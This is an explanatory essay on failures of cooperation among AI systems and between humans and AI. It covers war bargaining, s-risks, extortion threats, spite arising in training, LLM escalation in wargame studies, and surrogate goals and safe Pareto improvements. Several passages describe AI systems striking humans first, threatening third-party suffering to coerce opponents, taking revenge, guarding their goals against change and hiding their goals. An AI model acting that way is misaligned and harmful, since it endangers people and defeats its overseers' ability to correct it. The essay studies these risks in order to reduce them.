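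Humans and AI systems might disagree widely about who would win a war. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory, and there is no record of earlier wars between humans and AI. The systems may behave unpredictably in new situations and analyse evidence differently from people. Humans may also be overconfident, because many doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient tool. AI capabilities also grow with computing and data, sometimes in jumps, and systems that help to improve AI could speed this up. Humans would therefore have a reason to strike before AI grew stronger, and AI systems that expected this would have a reason to strike first.

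Goldstein adds a cause of escalation that matters once fighting has begun. Each side chooses between limited and total war, with these payoffs:

| | Other side limits the war | Other side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wage total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

This is a Stag Hunt, in which a side benefits from limiting the war only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. Focal points can help human enemies reach this confidence. These are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of these lines protect something that both sides have. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, so if they spared human ones, humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return.

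He gives good reasons to expect bargaining to be difficult, but doesn't estimate how likely war is. His argument also depends on AI systems acting together, either through something like a government or in looser groups, as in a civil war. The points about measurement and unfamiliar reasoning also apply to conflict between two AI systems, though less strongly if their designs are similar.

Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, more trade between humans and AI, and democratic institutions that include AI systems. But limiting growth runs into the same problem it is meant to solve, because it shifts power and depends on the other side keeping its promise. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict would have borders, and building them with varied designs, so that they would find it harder to unite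 against humans. Varied designs could also make AI systems less able to understand one another, and so more likely to fail at bargaining among themselves.

### Failing gracefully

Even if some failures are unavoidable, designers can try to make them less destructive. Baumann recommends that agents settle for partial cooperation when full cooperation is impossible. He also recommends that they resist exploitation but punish real or apparent defection proportionately, and he warns against permanent punishment (a "grim trigger").

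In the game with two fairness rules, for example, players who can't agree on a rule could each take the smaller of the two amounts that the rules would give them. Player 1 would get 6 and player 2 would get 6.7, a total of 12.7 out of a possible 14. But player 1 would then lose nothing by insisting on the rule it prefers, because it would get at least 6 whatever player 2 did. Both players would insist, and each would have a reason to invent a rule that favoured it even more.

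Disagreement must therefore carry a small penalty. Suppose both players lose a tenth of these amounts when they disagree, leaving them with 5.4 and 6. Giving way to an insistent opponent then earns slightly more points than insisting. Two agents that cannot give way still get 11.4 points in total, compared with zero in the original game.

A mild penalty also encourages players to insist more often. Suppose both randomise, as in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken. Both insist in about 1.7% of games when disagreement leaves them with nothing, and in about 35% with the mild penalty. Player 1 averages 6 and player 2 averages 6.7 in either case, so the mild penalty replaces a rare total loss with a frequent small one. The players may not care which they get, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone else who would suffer in a total breakdown. Self-interest alone may therefore not lead agents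 to limit the harm when they fail to agree, and their designers would have to make them do so.

Proportionate punishment also depends on measuring harm accurately. Suppose each side retaliates with 80% of the harm it believes it has suffered. If both are right about the harm, an accidental injury of 10 leads to retaliation of 8, then 6.4, and the feud dies out. If both overestimate their injuries by 30%, each response is 4% larger than the one before, and the feud grows. An agent facing an unfamiliar kind of opponent would need to retaliate less than seems fair to it, but enough to make exploitation unprofitable. Baumann's thesis proposes graceful failure as a design goal but does not test whether learning agents can find this balance.

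## How could a failure of cooperation between AI systems cause severe suffering?

When two AI systems fail to reach a deal, each gets less than it could have had, but this need not hurt anyone. If two trading programs can't agree on a price, for example, their owners lose some money. Baumann and Clifton worry about breakdowns that harm people, animals or other beings that can suffer. A failed bargain causes that kind of harm only if several other things also go wrong.

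### What counts as an s-risk

The worst outcomes of this kind are s-risks, short for suffering risks. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni) uses a 2016 definition by Althaus and Gloor, which describes them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The threshold varies between sources. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) defines it as suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far, while *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires several orders of magnitude more than current suffering.

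Factory farming falls short of that standard, although the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. A thousand times as many would be 70 trillion a year, which is hard to imagine on one planet, so writers on s-risks often discuss space settlement and software that can suffer. A war between AI systems on Earth could cause terrible suffering without being an s-risk.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

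- An agential s-risk is one in which somebody causes suffering on purpose, out of cruelty or revenge, or to put pressure on an opponent.
- An incidental s-risk is a by-product of the pursuit of some other goal. Factory farming works this way on a smaller scale, because its purpose is cheap meat.
- A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent at all. An example would be wild animals suffering on many planets.

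Conflict between AI systems could lead to agential or incidental s-risks. It can't create a natural s-risk, but it might destroy a civilisation that would have relieved natural suffering.

### From a failed deal to suffering

A failure of cooperation between AI systems causes severe suffering if all of the following are true:

1. Several powerful systems exist, and their aims conflict.
2. Some of them fail to agree.
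3. At least one has the means to cause suffering, and either a reason to do so or too little reason to avoid it.
4. Beings that can suffer are within its reach.
5. Nobody stops it.

Conflicting aims are the easiest of these to defend, because companies and governments already have them and will build systems to serve them. Developers could avoid the problem by building one joint system. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) considers this preferable from an altruistic point of view, but gives at least weak reasons for developers to prefer separate, compatible systems.

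Even capable AI systems could fail to reach an agreement if they have private information and nobody can enforce their promises. This step of the argument fails if the systems can prove what they claim and bind themselves to what they promise. stefan.torges argues that developers can't safely leave the systems to solve this problem themselves.

AI systems will probably become more able to cause suffering as their other abilities grow, but it is harder to establish why they would do so. DiGiovanni notes that most of the goals an agent could have would leave it indifferent to suffering. But if the agent is in conflict with an opponent that cares about suffering, causing it or threatening to cause it becomes useful. If threats bring no advantage and neither side is vengeful, the remaining source of suffering is the incidental damage from a war.

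A failure of cooperation between AI systems could cause severe suffering to people and animals, but suffering on the scale of an s-risk would probably require a new kind of victim.

Governments or other AI systems might intervene, and a war might end before it did much harm. The suffering would last longest if the winner could make its policy permanent. DiGiovanni argues that an AI system with fixed goals will try to protect them from change, because it judges every plan, including a plan to change its goals, by its current goals. If such a system defeated its rivals, whatever it did to its victims could continue for a very long time.

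### Would one dominant system remove the danger?

One objection is that these dilemmas would be irrelevant if a single AI system dominated. In *Mechanism design for AI*, Baumann thought such a decisive lead relatively unlikely but gave no argument for this, so the objection needs a fuller answer.

Eight years later, no developer has such a lead. In late 2026 at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are building models at or near the frontier, and other American and Chinese companies are competing with them. But the number of companies today is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Clifton observes that one might expect a single dominant actor to be more likely if capabilities jump rapidly than if they improve gradually.

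DiGiovanni adds that dominance reduces the chance of conflict only once an actor has achieved it. Until then, rivals that see themselves falling behind have a reason to attack while they still can. Dominance also might not last. He notes that if civilisations settle space, the distances between them could make coordination very hard, so several independent powers could emerge again.

The objection is right about the danger from conflict, but it doesn't follow that we should want a single dominant system. Such a system could also cause an s-risk without any conflict, for example by running painful simulations or by serving a cruel ruler whom nobody could remove. *The polarity problem* suggests that scenarios with several powerful systems tend to be safer than those with one, but it covers AI safety in general and doesn't show that s-risks in particular are less likely with several systems.

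### Why would a rational agent carry out a threat?

Threats give an agent that is indifferent to suffering a reason to cause it. But as Clifton points out, carrying out a threat also hurts the threatener, which has to use resources to do the harm and may face retaliation or legal action. Once the target has refused, the threatener seems to have nothing to gain by going ahead. A rational threatener would therefore back down, a rational target would expect this and refuse, and there would be no point in making threats.

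This reasoning looks at each threat only after it has failed. Suppose a threat gains 150 when the target yields, which happens 80% of the time, and costs 100 to carry out when the target refuses. An agent that always follows through earns an average of

0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 100 = 100

per threat. It would prefer every target to yield, and it loses 100 whenever one doesn't. But it carries out one threat in five because the policy as a whole is profitable.

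The agent still needs something to hold it to the policy after a refusal. It might have bound itself in advance, for example by changing its own code in a way that the target can check. Its reputation could have the same effect. Suppose that backing down once would lead all later targets to refuse, and that after each threat there is a probability δ of another opportunity. Following through then costs 100 now and preserves future threats worth

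100δ / (1 − δ)

on average. This is more than 100 whenever δ is above one half, so a threatener that expects to make more threats can have a purely selfish reason to carry out this one.

A target may refuse because it thinks the threat is a bluff, or because it has committed never to give in. A target that knew the threat was real and had made no such commitment would yield whenever the threatened harm seemed worse to it than the demand. Perfectly informed agents might therefore make threats without ever having to carry them out. The 20% in the example stands for the mistakes and clashing commitments that would remain among real agents.

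With these figures, threats are profitable as long as more than 40% of targets yield. Targets could end them by refusing more often, but refusing is itself a social dilemma, because the target that refuses suffers the harm while everyone who might have been threatened later benefits.

This defence would be much harder if threateners lost less by carrying out their threats. If the loss were 10 instead of 100, making threats would benefit them on average even if 93% of targets refused. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that coercion could become easier and more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect, if AI systems get better at attacking other systems without a matching improvement in defence.

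Unless the threatener cares about the victims, its average gain is 100 whether carrying out the threat would hurt one person or a billion.

### How concern for others attracts threats

A threat to make third parties suffer works only against a target that cares about them, just as a kidnapper needs somebody who wants the hostage back.

To put numbers on this, suppose a target would give up 0.2 points of its own resources to prevent one unit of suffering in others. To extract 150 points, the threatener has to threaten just over 750 units of suffering. Let that much suffering cost it 100 points to inflict, as in the example above, and let the cost grow in proportion to the suffering. The threatener's prospects then depend on how much the target cares:

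| Points the target would give up per unit of suffering | Suffering the threatener must threaten | Cost of carrying it out | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 750 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.03 | 5,000 | 667 | −13 |
| 0 | No amount works | – | – |

A threatener has to threaten more suffering to move a target that cares less about it. The target in the second row cares half as much as the one in the first, so moving it would take a threat of twice as much suffering. A target that cares very little is safe because the threat needed to move it would be too large. Larger demands also require larger threats. To extract 1,500 points from the most concerned target, the threatener would have to threaten 7,500 units of suffering.

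Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss a similar problem in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. Competitors are likely to offer an aligned AI system worse deals if they see it as less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know what determines the system's preferences or may have already committed to a bargaining position.

An AI system that is indifferent to suffering is harder to threaten in this way, but its indifference also leaves it more willing to threaten others. It would be better to build systems that care about suffering and make that concern harder to exploit, for instance by adding a surrogate goal so that threats target something harmless instead.

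### Retaliation and the by-products of war

A feud that grows because each side overestimates its own injuries can cause suffering even when nobody is trying to extort anything. Baumann adds that extreme conflict tends to strengthen sadism, hatred between groups and the desire for revenge. He also thinks the sides in an escalating war might try to force each other to yield by threatening to bring about worst-case outcomes.

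The evidence for this comes from human wars. The people directing an AI system might become crueller if it were losing, even if the system itself did not, and they could then use it to take revenge on a scale that no army could manage.

War also hurts those whom neither side wants to hurt. An AI system might destroy a rival's electricity supply only to shut down the rival's computers, but hospitals and farms depend on the same supply. The system could harm patients and farm animals simply because protecting them would make the attack slower or less effective.

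Suffering could also be a by-product of planning. Baumann suggests that an AI system might simulate people to predict what they would do in a conflict. If the simulations were detailed enough for the simulated people to be sentient, running them could cause suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mindcrime". A system that tested a thousand plans on a simulated city of a million people would create a billion simulated lives.

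DiGiovanni points out that detailed simulations may give more accurate forecasts, and that agents might leave the suffering in to keep them accurate or to save effort. Cruder simulations might still predict behaviour well enough, and a system that cared about suffering could choose them. But a war would strengthen the motives to seek accuracy and save effort. The warring sides might also force sentient software to do their computing. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk from forced work would be unlikely by default if it were very easy to design such software not to suffer, but nobody knows how easy that would be.

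### Spite learned in training

A spiteful agent wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. It may direct its spite at everyone, at a particular group, or only at those it believes have wronged it. Spite makes deals harder to reach, and it can outlast the conflict, because an agent that values its enemy's suffering has a reason to keep causing harm after it has won.

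Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce spite without anyone intending it:

- **Bargaining advantage.** Opponents concede more to an agent that they believe is willing to suffer losses in a fight, so training may favour agents that really are spiteful.
- **Competition.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, hurting a rival helps as much as doing well. An agent that gives up 1 point to take 3 from its rival gains 2 points on it.
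- **Imitation.** People often retaliate when it does them no good, and an agent trained on their behaviour may learn to do the same.
- **Faulty generalisation.** An agent may learn to punish in situations where punishment is useful and then punish far too harshly elsewhere.

Successful cooperation in training can hide a problem of the last kind. Two agents may learn to cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. While both cooperate, neither carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. If one of them later meets a partner that defects by mistake, it would punish that partner forever.

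Human behavior provides some evidence that punishment can occur even when it doesn't serve its purpose. Vengefulness probably evolved because it deters attacks, but Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review which found that people don't seem to be thinking about deterrence when they take revenge. They sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. But a general wish to harm everyone is rare in humans, which suggests that vengeful AI systems are a more realistic worry than sadistic ones.

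An AI system might also come to pursue suffering through a training error that DiGiovanni calls a "near miss". Most failed attempts to give a system human values would leave it indifferent to suffering. But if the attempt almost succeeds, suffering matters to the system, and a small mistake could make it seek suffering instead of avoiding it. A mistake like this happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. Developers would probably notice such an obvious failure, but they might miss one that appeared only in rare situations.

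To make spite less likely, Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their own scores rather than by whether they beat others, replacing some purely competitive games in training, and filtering out vengeful examples. They suggest searching for situations that provoke spite and penalising it there. They aren't confident that these measures would work on a system whose developers have already lost control of its goals. The measures would work only if developers could predict how motives learned early in training affect the system's final goals, or if the system ended up pursuing roughly what training rewarded. Macé and colleagues also lack a reliable way to tell spite from justified punishment.

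### What depends on AI sentience

An AI system can threaten, punish or wage war without feeling anything. Most of the routes above depend on whether its victims can suffer, as people and many animals can.

| Route | Possible victims | If software can't suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Anyone the target cares about | People and animals remain at risk |
| Retaliation and spite | The other side and its supporters | People and animals remain at risk |
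| Damage from war | Bystanders | People and animals remain at risk |
| Simulations and forced computing | Sentient software | No suffering |

Whether software could be sentient is an open question, but Baumann thinks it is at least plausible and notes that many popular theories of consciousness allow for it in principle.

Sentient software matters mainly because it could increase the scale of suffering. Software can be copied, so a conflict that could harm billions of people might harm vastly more digital minds. Without sentient software, an s-risk would need some other enormous population, such as people or animals spread over many planets, which is possible but puts the danger much further in the future.

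Beliefs about sentience also matter. A target may give in to a threat against simulated people because it believes they can suffer, even if they can't. If they can suffer but the threatener believes otherwise, it may cause immense suffering without knowing it.

### What simulated crises show

Hammond and colleagues list conflict as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail. They define it broadly, as any outcome, among parties whose aims partly differ, that could have been better for one without being worse for another. This covers both overfishing and nuclear war, so evidence of conflict in this sense is not by itself evidence of violence, let alone of an s-risk.

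One example from Hammond and colleagues is a 2024 benchmark in which groups of agents shared fish stocks, pastures or limits on pollution. It tested 15 language models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Agents can also put people in danger through simple misunderstanding, even when their aims don't conflict. In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, which required drivers to pull over to opposite sides for emergency vehicles. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

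Military simulations come closer to the feared kind of conflict. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight fictional nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the agents responded to one another over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five models tested initially escalated in every scenario, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. Arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. Some escalations were sudden, a few led to the use of nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted them.

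Those models are now old, and later results varied with the model and its role. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models were most aggressive when they played the United States. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models into simulated nuclear crises and found sophisticated reasoning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Better reasoning wouldn't by itself make such models safe, since rational states can have reasons to bluff and fight.

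These simulations provide only limited evidence about severe suffering. Choosing to attack from a list of options hurts nobody, and a model playing a government may be imitating what people have written about crises. The games mainly test whether the agents can avoid escalation. They don't test the step that most needs evidence, which is whether a system pursuing its own aims would make third parties suffer to put pressure on an opponent.

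They are more relevant to the near future, when people may rely on AI advice during a crisis. Hammond and colleagues report that companies such as Palantir have already built military planning tools that use language models. But they note that reliable systems could help people avoid needless escalation by taking in more information and judging their own uncertainty better.

### How likely is it?

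Baumann and DiGiovanni offer qualitative estimates. Baumann argues that the probability of s-risks is not negligible, mainly because they could come about in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. He mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very unlikely: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue goals other than increasing suffering.

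The existence of many possible routes makes some s-risk more likely, but it doesn't make the route through AI conflict more likely. That route requires all five steps. If each step had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be about 3%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 1 in 100,000. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, of how much the answer depends on guesses that nobody can yet check.

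Baumann warns against assuming that the scenarios that come easily to mind are the likely ones, and says that all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. How much a small probability should worry us also depends partly on our moral views. On views that give special weight to preventing suffering, even an unlikely s-risk can deserve priority. According to DiGiovanni, classical utilitarians, who count happiness as well as suffering, may reasonably put more effort into securing a flourishing future if s-risks are improbable enough.

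## Can threats be made harmless in advance?

A threat does most of its harm when the target refuses and the threatener carries it out. One proposal is to prepare for these cases so that nobody gets hurt.

Suppose an AI agent makes business decisions for Bob. A rival, Alice, tells the agent she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. But Bob has built the agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as equally bad, so she can threaten to do that instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob is unharmed.

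A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats towards something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent the burning of money. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

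The threatener in the previous section's example gained 150 points when a target yielded, which happened 80% of the time, and lost 100 when it carried out a threat. Suppose that yielding costs the owner the same 150 points, and that a carried-out threat does 500 points of harm. The averages per threat are then:

| | Real threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss from yielding | 120 | 120 |
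| Owner's loss from carried-out threats | 100 | 0 |
| Threatener's gain | 100 | 100 |

A surrogate goal removes the harm that follows a refusal, including any harm to third parties. It doesn't protect anyone's money from extortion, because the agent yields as often as before and the owner still loses 120 points per threat.

The original example, from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, is an agent that fears death threats and makes itself care about preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres are so rare that the new goal wouldn't normally affect its behaviour. Baumann adds that it may be safer for the agent to mind larger spheres more, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to create a bigger one instead of adding a death threat.

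### Improving a game without predicting it

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how agents are instructed that leaves every party at least as well off however the agents would have played. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army:

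| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both commissions raise one. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, which form a game of Chicken. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries go to war.

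The parliaments can improve on this by jointly instructing their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country, although it is really worth 1. The commissions then face the same four payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Where there would have been a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and all the other outcomes are worth what they were.

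To state this generally, let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play a game G. The original players don't know what it will be. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every player i,

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty,

where uᵢ is the player's true payoff, not the one in the instructions.

If the commissions would have randomised as in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, and war would have followed one time in 16. In that case, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would always have fought, each country gains 4, and if they would never have fought, nothing changes. The parliaments don't have to know which of these is true or agree on what a fair division would be.

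The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because commissioners who care more about their country than about their instructions may demand the desert more often once they know that a clash is harmless. Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5.

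Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that showing that a representative follows altered preferences takes a great deal of transparency, which seems out of reach when the people deciding have a stake in the outcome. They propose commitments that others can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Sharing it is worth 2 to each, a country that takes it by force gets 5 and the other 0, and a naval war is worth −10 to each. If both expect to get the 5, they can't agree on any single outcome, because none gives both more than 3.5.

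Instead, the countries write their moves on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They have agreed in advance what they will really do after each combination of moves, using lotteries where necessary. An outcome that was worth v to a country is now worth

0.6v + 2

so 5 remains 5, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. The new game has the same structure as the old one, and no outcome is worse for either country.

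But −4 is an average. After a clash on paper, the countries share the seaway with 50% probability and otherwise fight a real war. A clash has to remain bad for them, or the game would have a different structure.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) offers a way around this by letting players also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. The two countries could then share the seaway after a clash and each destroy 6 points, which again leaves them with −4. They would gain nothing, but everyone else who would have suffered in the war would be spared. The paper also allows payments between players and contracts with outside parties. In randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments, made safe Pareto improvements considerably more frequent and larger.

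### Programs that renegotiate

A player that does have beliefs about what the other side will do may still refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it fears weakening its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when such players would accept one. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting.

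In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. This can happen if each player believes the other's assistant will probably give way, and so submits one that always insists on that player's own favourite slot.

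A renegotiating program adds a second stage:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate.
2. It works out what the two original programs would do.
3. If both programs propose the same Pareto improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it does what its original program would have done.

The assistants could, for instance, replace every failed meeting with a meeting in the third slot. But they might propose different improvements, which would bring back the bargaining problem they were trying to solve. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.

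With such programs, each player can secure its part of what is called the Pareto meet minimum. This is the lowest payoff that the player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome:

min over Pareto-optimal outcomes a of uᵢ(a)

In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each player, so neither does worse than if it had given in completely. Accepting the minimum is safe because it offers the other player no more than that player's worst Pareto-optimal outcome would. The other player therefore gains nothing by bargaining harder in response. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can't guarantee more than this in general.

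The guarantee helps when a breakdown is worse for both sides than surrender, as in Chicken. It doesn't help in the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, where war was worth 30 to each side. The worst Pareto-optimal split leaves a side with nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is 0, less than either side gets by fighting. They might still renegotiate to something better than war, but the theorem doesn't ensure it.

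The proof assumes that players know all the payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and submit their programs at the same time. It also assumes they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked when they wrote the paper, questions several of these assumptions. An opponent might bargain harder against any program that renegotiates, regardless of how it does so. According to the agenda, the main algorithm also needs reworking because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

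### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a threat to burn money as it would treat a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate is to burn the company's own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

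The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, in versions from November 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. All were more than two years old when the study appeared in April 2026. Before adding the surrogate goal, the researchers had to write elaborate instructions just to get the models to behave sensibly. In early tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones.

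Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would answer the matching real threat. The researchers did this only with GPT-3.5.
- **Three steps.** One request asks the model whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second asks the model to rewrite it as the matching real threat. A third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, asks for a decision.
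- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step methods separate the requests because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its input shows that the threat is harmless. In the last step, the input contains only an ordinary threat.

The main test compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it originally gave in to the matching real ones. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting was much worse. For GPT-3.5, the three-step result covers only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to do the translation.

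The researchers also tested whether the models started trying to stop money from being burned when nobody had made a threat. An agent with this fault might, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes in protest. The researchers measured how much each method changed the probability that the model would act to save the money across 1,216 scenarios.

| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Typical change outside threats |
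|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 points |

The researchers regard a change of more than 10 points as unacceptable in most circumstances. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, but not GPT-4's, apparently because Claude refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores.

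Newer models would probably follow the plain prompt better, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them. The experiment also had no threatener, so it shows how an agent responds to each kind of threat, but not whether a real opponent would choose the harmless one. Finally, the models could only give in or refuse. A real business facing hostile advertisements could also run its own, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be.

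### Would the threatener switch targets?

A threatener will switch to the harmless threat only if it works at least as well as the real one. In the example with 150 points at stake, a threatener whose target yields with probability y gains an average of

150y − 100(1 − y) = 250y − 100

per threat. If the agent yields to 80% of real threats but only 78% of surrogate threats, the threatener averages 100 with the first kind and 95 with the second. It will keep making real threats, and the surrogate goal protects nobody. An error of a few percentage points therefore matters a great deal if it is in the wrong direction.

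Even a perfect match leaves the threatener indifferent between real threats and threats against the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to yield to real threats. If the agent yielded to 75% of them, the threatener would gain 12.5 points by switching to the surrogate goal. But if the threatener ignored the surrogate goal, the agent would refuse 25% of the time instead of 20%, and the average harm from the threats would rise from 100 to 125.

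The threatener must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. People usually infer what others care about from what they do, but in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that an agent that pursues only its original goals when it isn't being threatened never shows that it cares about platinum spheres. It could show this by spending some resources on preventing them, but those resources would be wasted as far as its original goals are concerned. He hopes developers can avoid this conflict by building AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone.

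The agent may also have reasons to hide or remove the goal. Once it really cares about the spheres, it would prefer that nobody knew, and it might protect them with another surrogate goal. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar device, considered this instability one reason the device would fail. Baumann thinks the agent could solve this by committing not to change its goals again, and that it is easier to announce a surrogate goal before adopting it.

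The delegation also has to bind Bob. He doesn't care whether Alice burns her money, so if he can overrule his agent after a threat, she has no reason to expect a concession. The three-step method may have an advantage here, because an outsider could inspect the code that passes every surrogate threat through translation. But the outsider would also need to know that Bob will keep using that code.

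Some threateners won't switch even if they believe all this. One that wants its victim to suffer gets nothing from burning money. Others may find the real threat more efficient because it pressures several targets at once. In Baumann's example, a death threat frightens the victim's whole family, but if each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, no single harmless threat frightens them all. Relatives would need surrogate goals that overlap as much as their original ones, and he sees no obvious way for many separate agents to arrange this.

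### Would there be more threats?

Making platinum spheres is legal, unlike making death threats, and a harmless threat may also do less damage to the threatener's reputation, so the threatener could lose less by carrying it out. Suppose the threatener loses 60 points by carrying out a surrogate threat, compared with 100 for a real one. Surrogate threats would then benefit the threatener on average if more than 29% of targets yielded, compared with 40% for real threats, so some agents that would never have threatened anyone might start.

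Making the two threats equally expensive doesn't solve the problem, because the owner rarely knows what each would cost the threatener. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this with two uncertain costs that only the threatener knows. The threatener chooses whichever threat is cheaper for it. If each cost has a standard deviation of 1 and the surrogate threat is cheaper by μ on average, the probability that the threatener chooses it is

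Φ(μ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A larger μ deflects more threats but also strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. Under the Nash bargaining solution, it can extract an extra half point for every point it saves.

To see how this works out, let each cost have a standard deviation of 20 points, and let carried-out threats do an average of 100 points of harm per threat without a surrogate goal, as before:

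| Average saving for the threatener | Threats deflected | Harm avoided per threat | Owner's bargaining loss | Net gain to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 6 | 44 |
| 20 | 76% | 76 | 12 | 64 |
| 40 | 92% | 92 | 21 | 72 |
| 60 | 98% | 98 | 30 | 68 |

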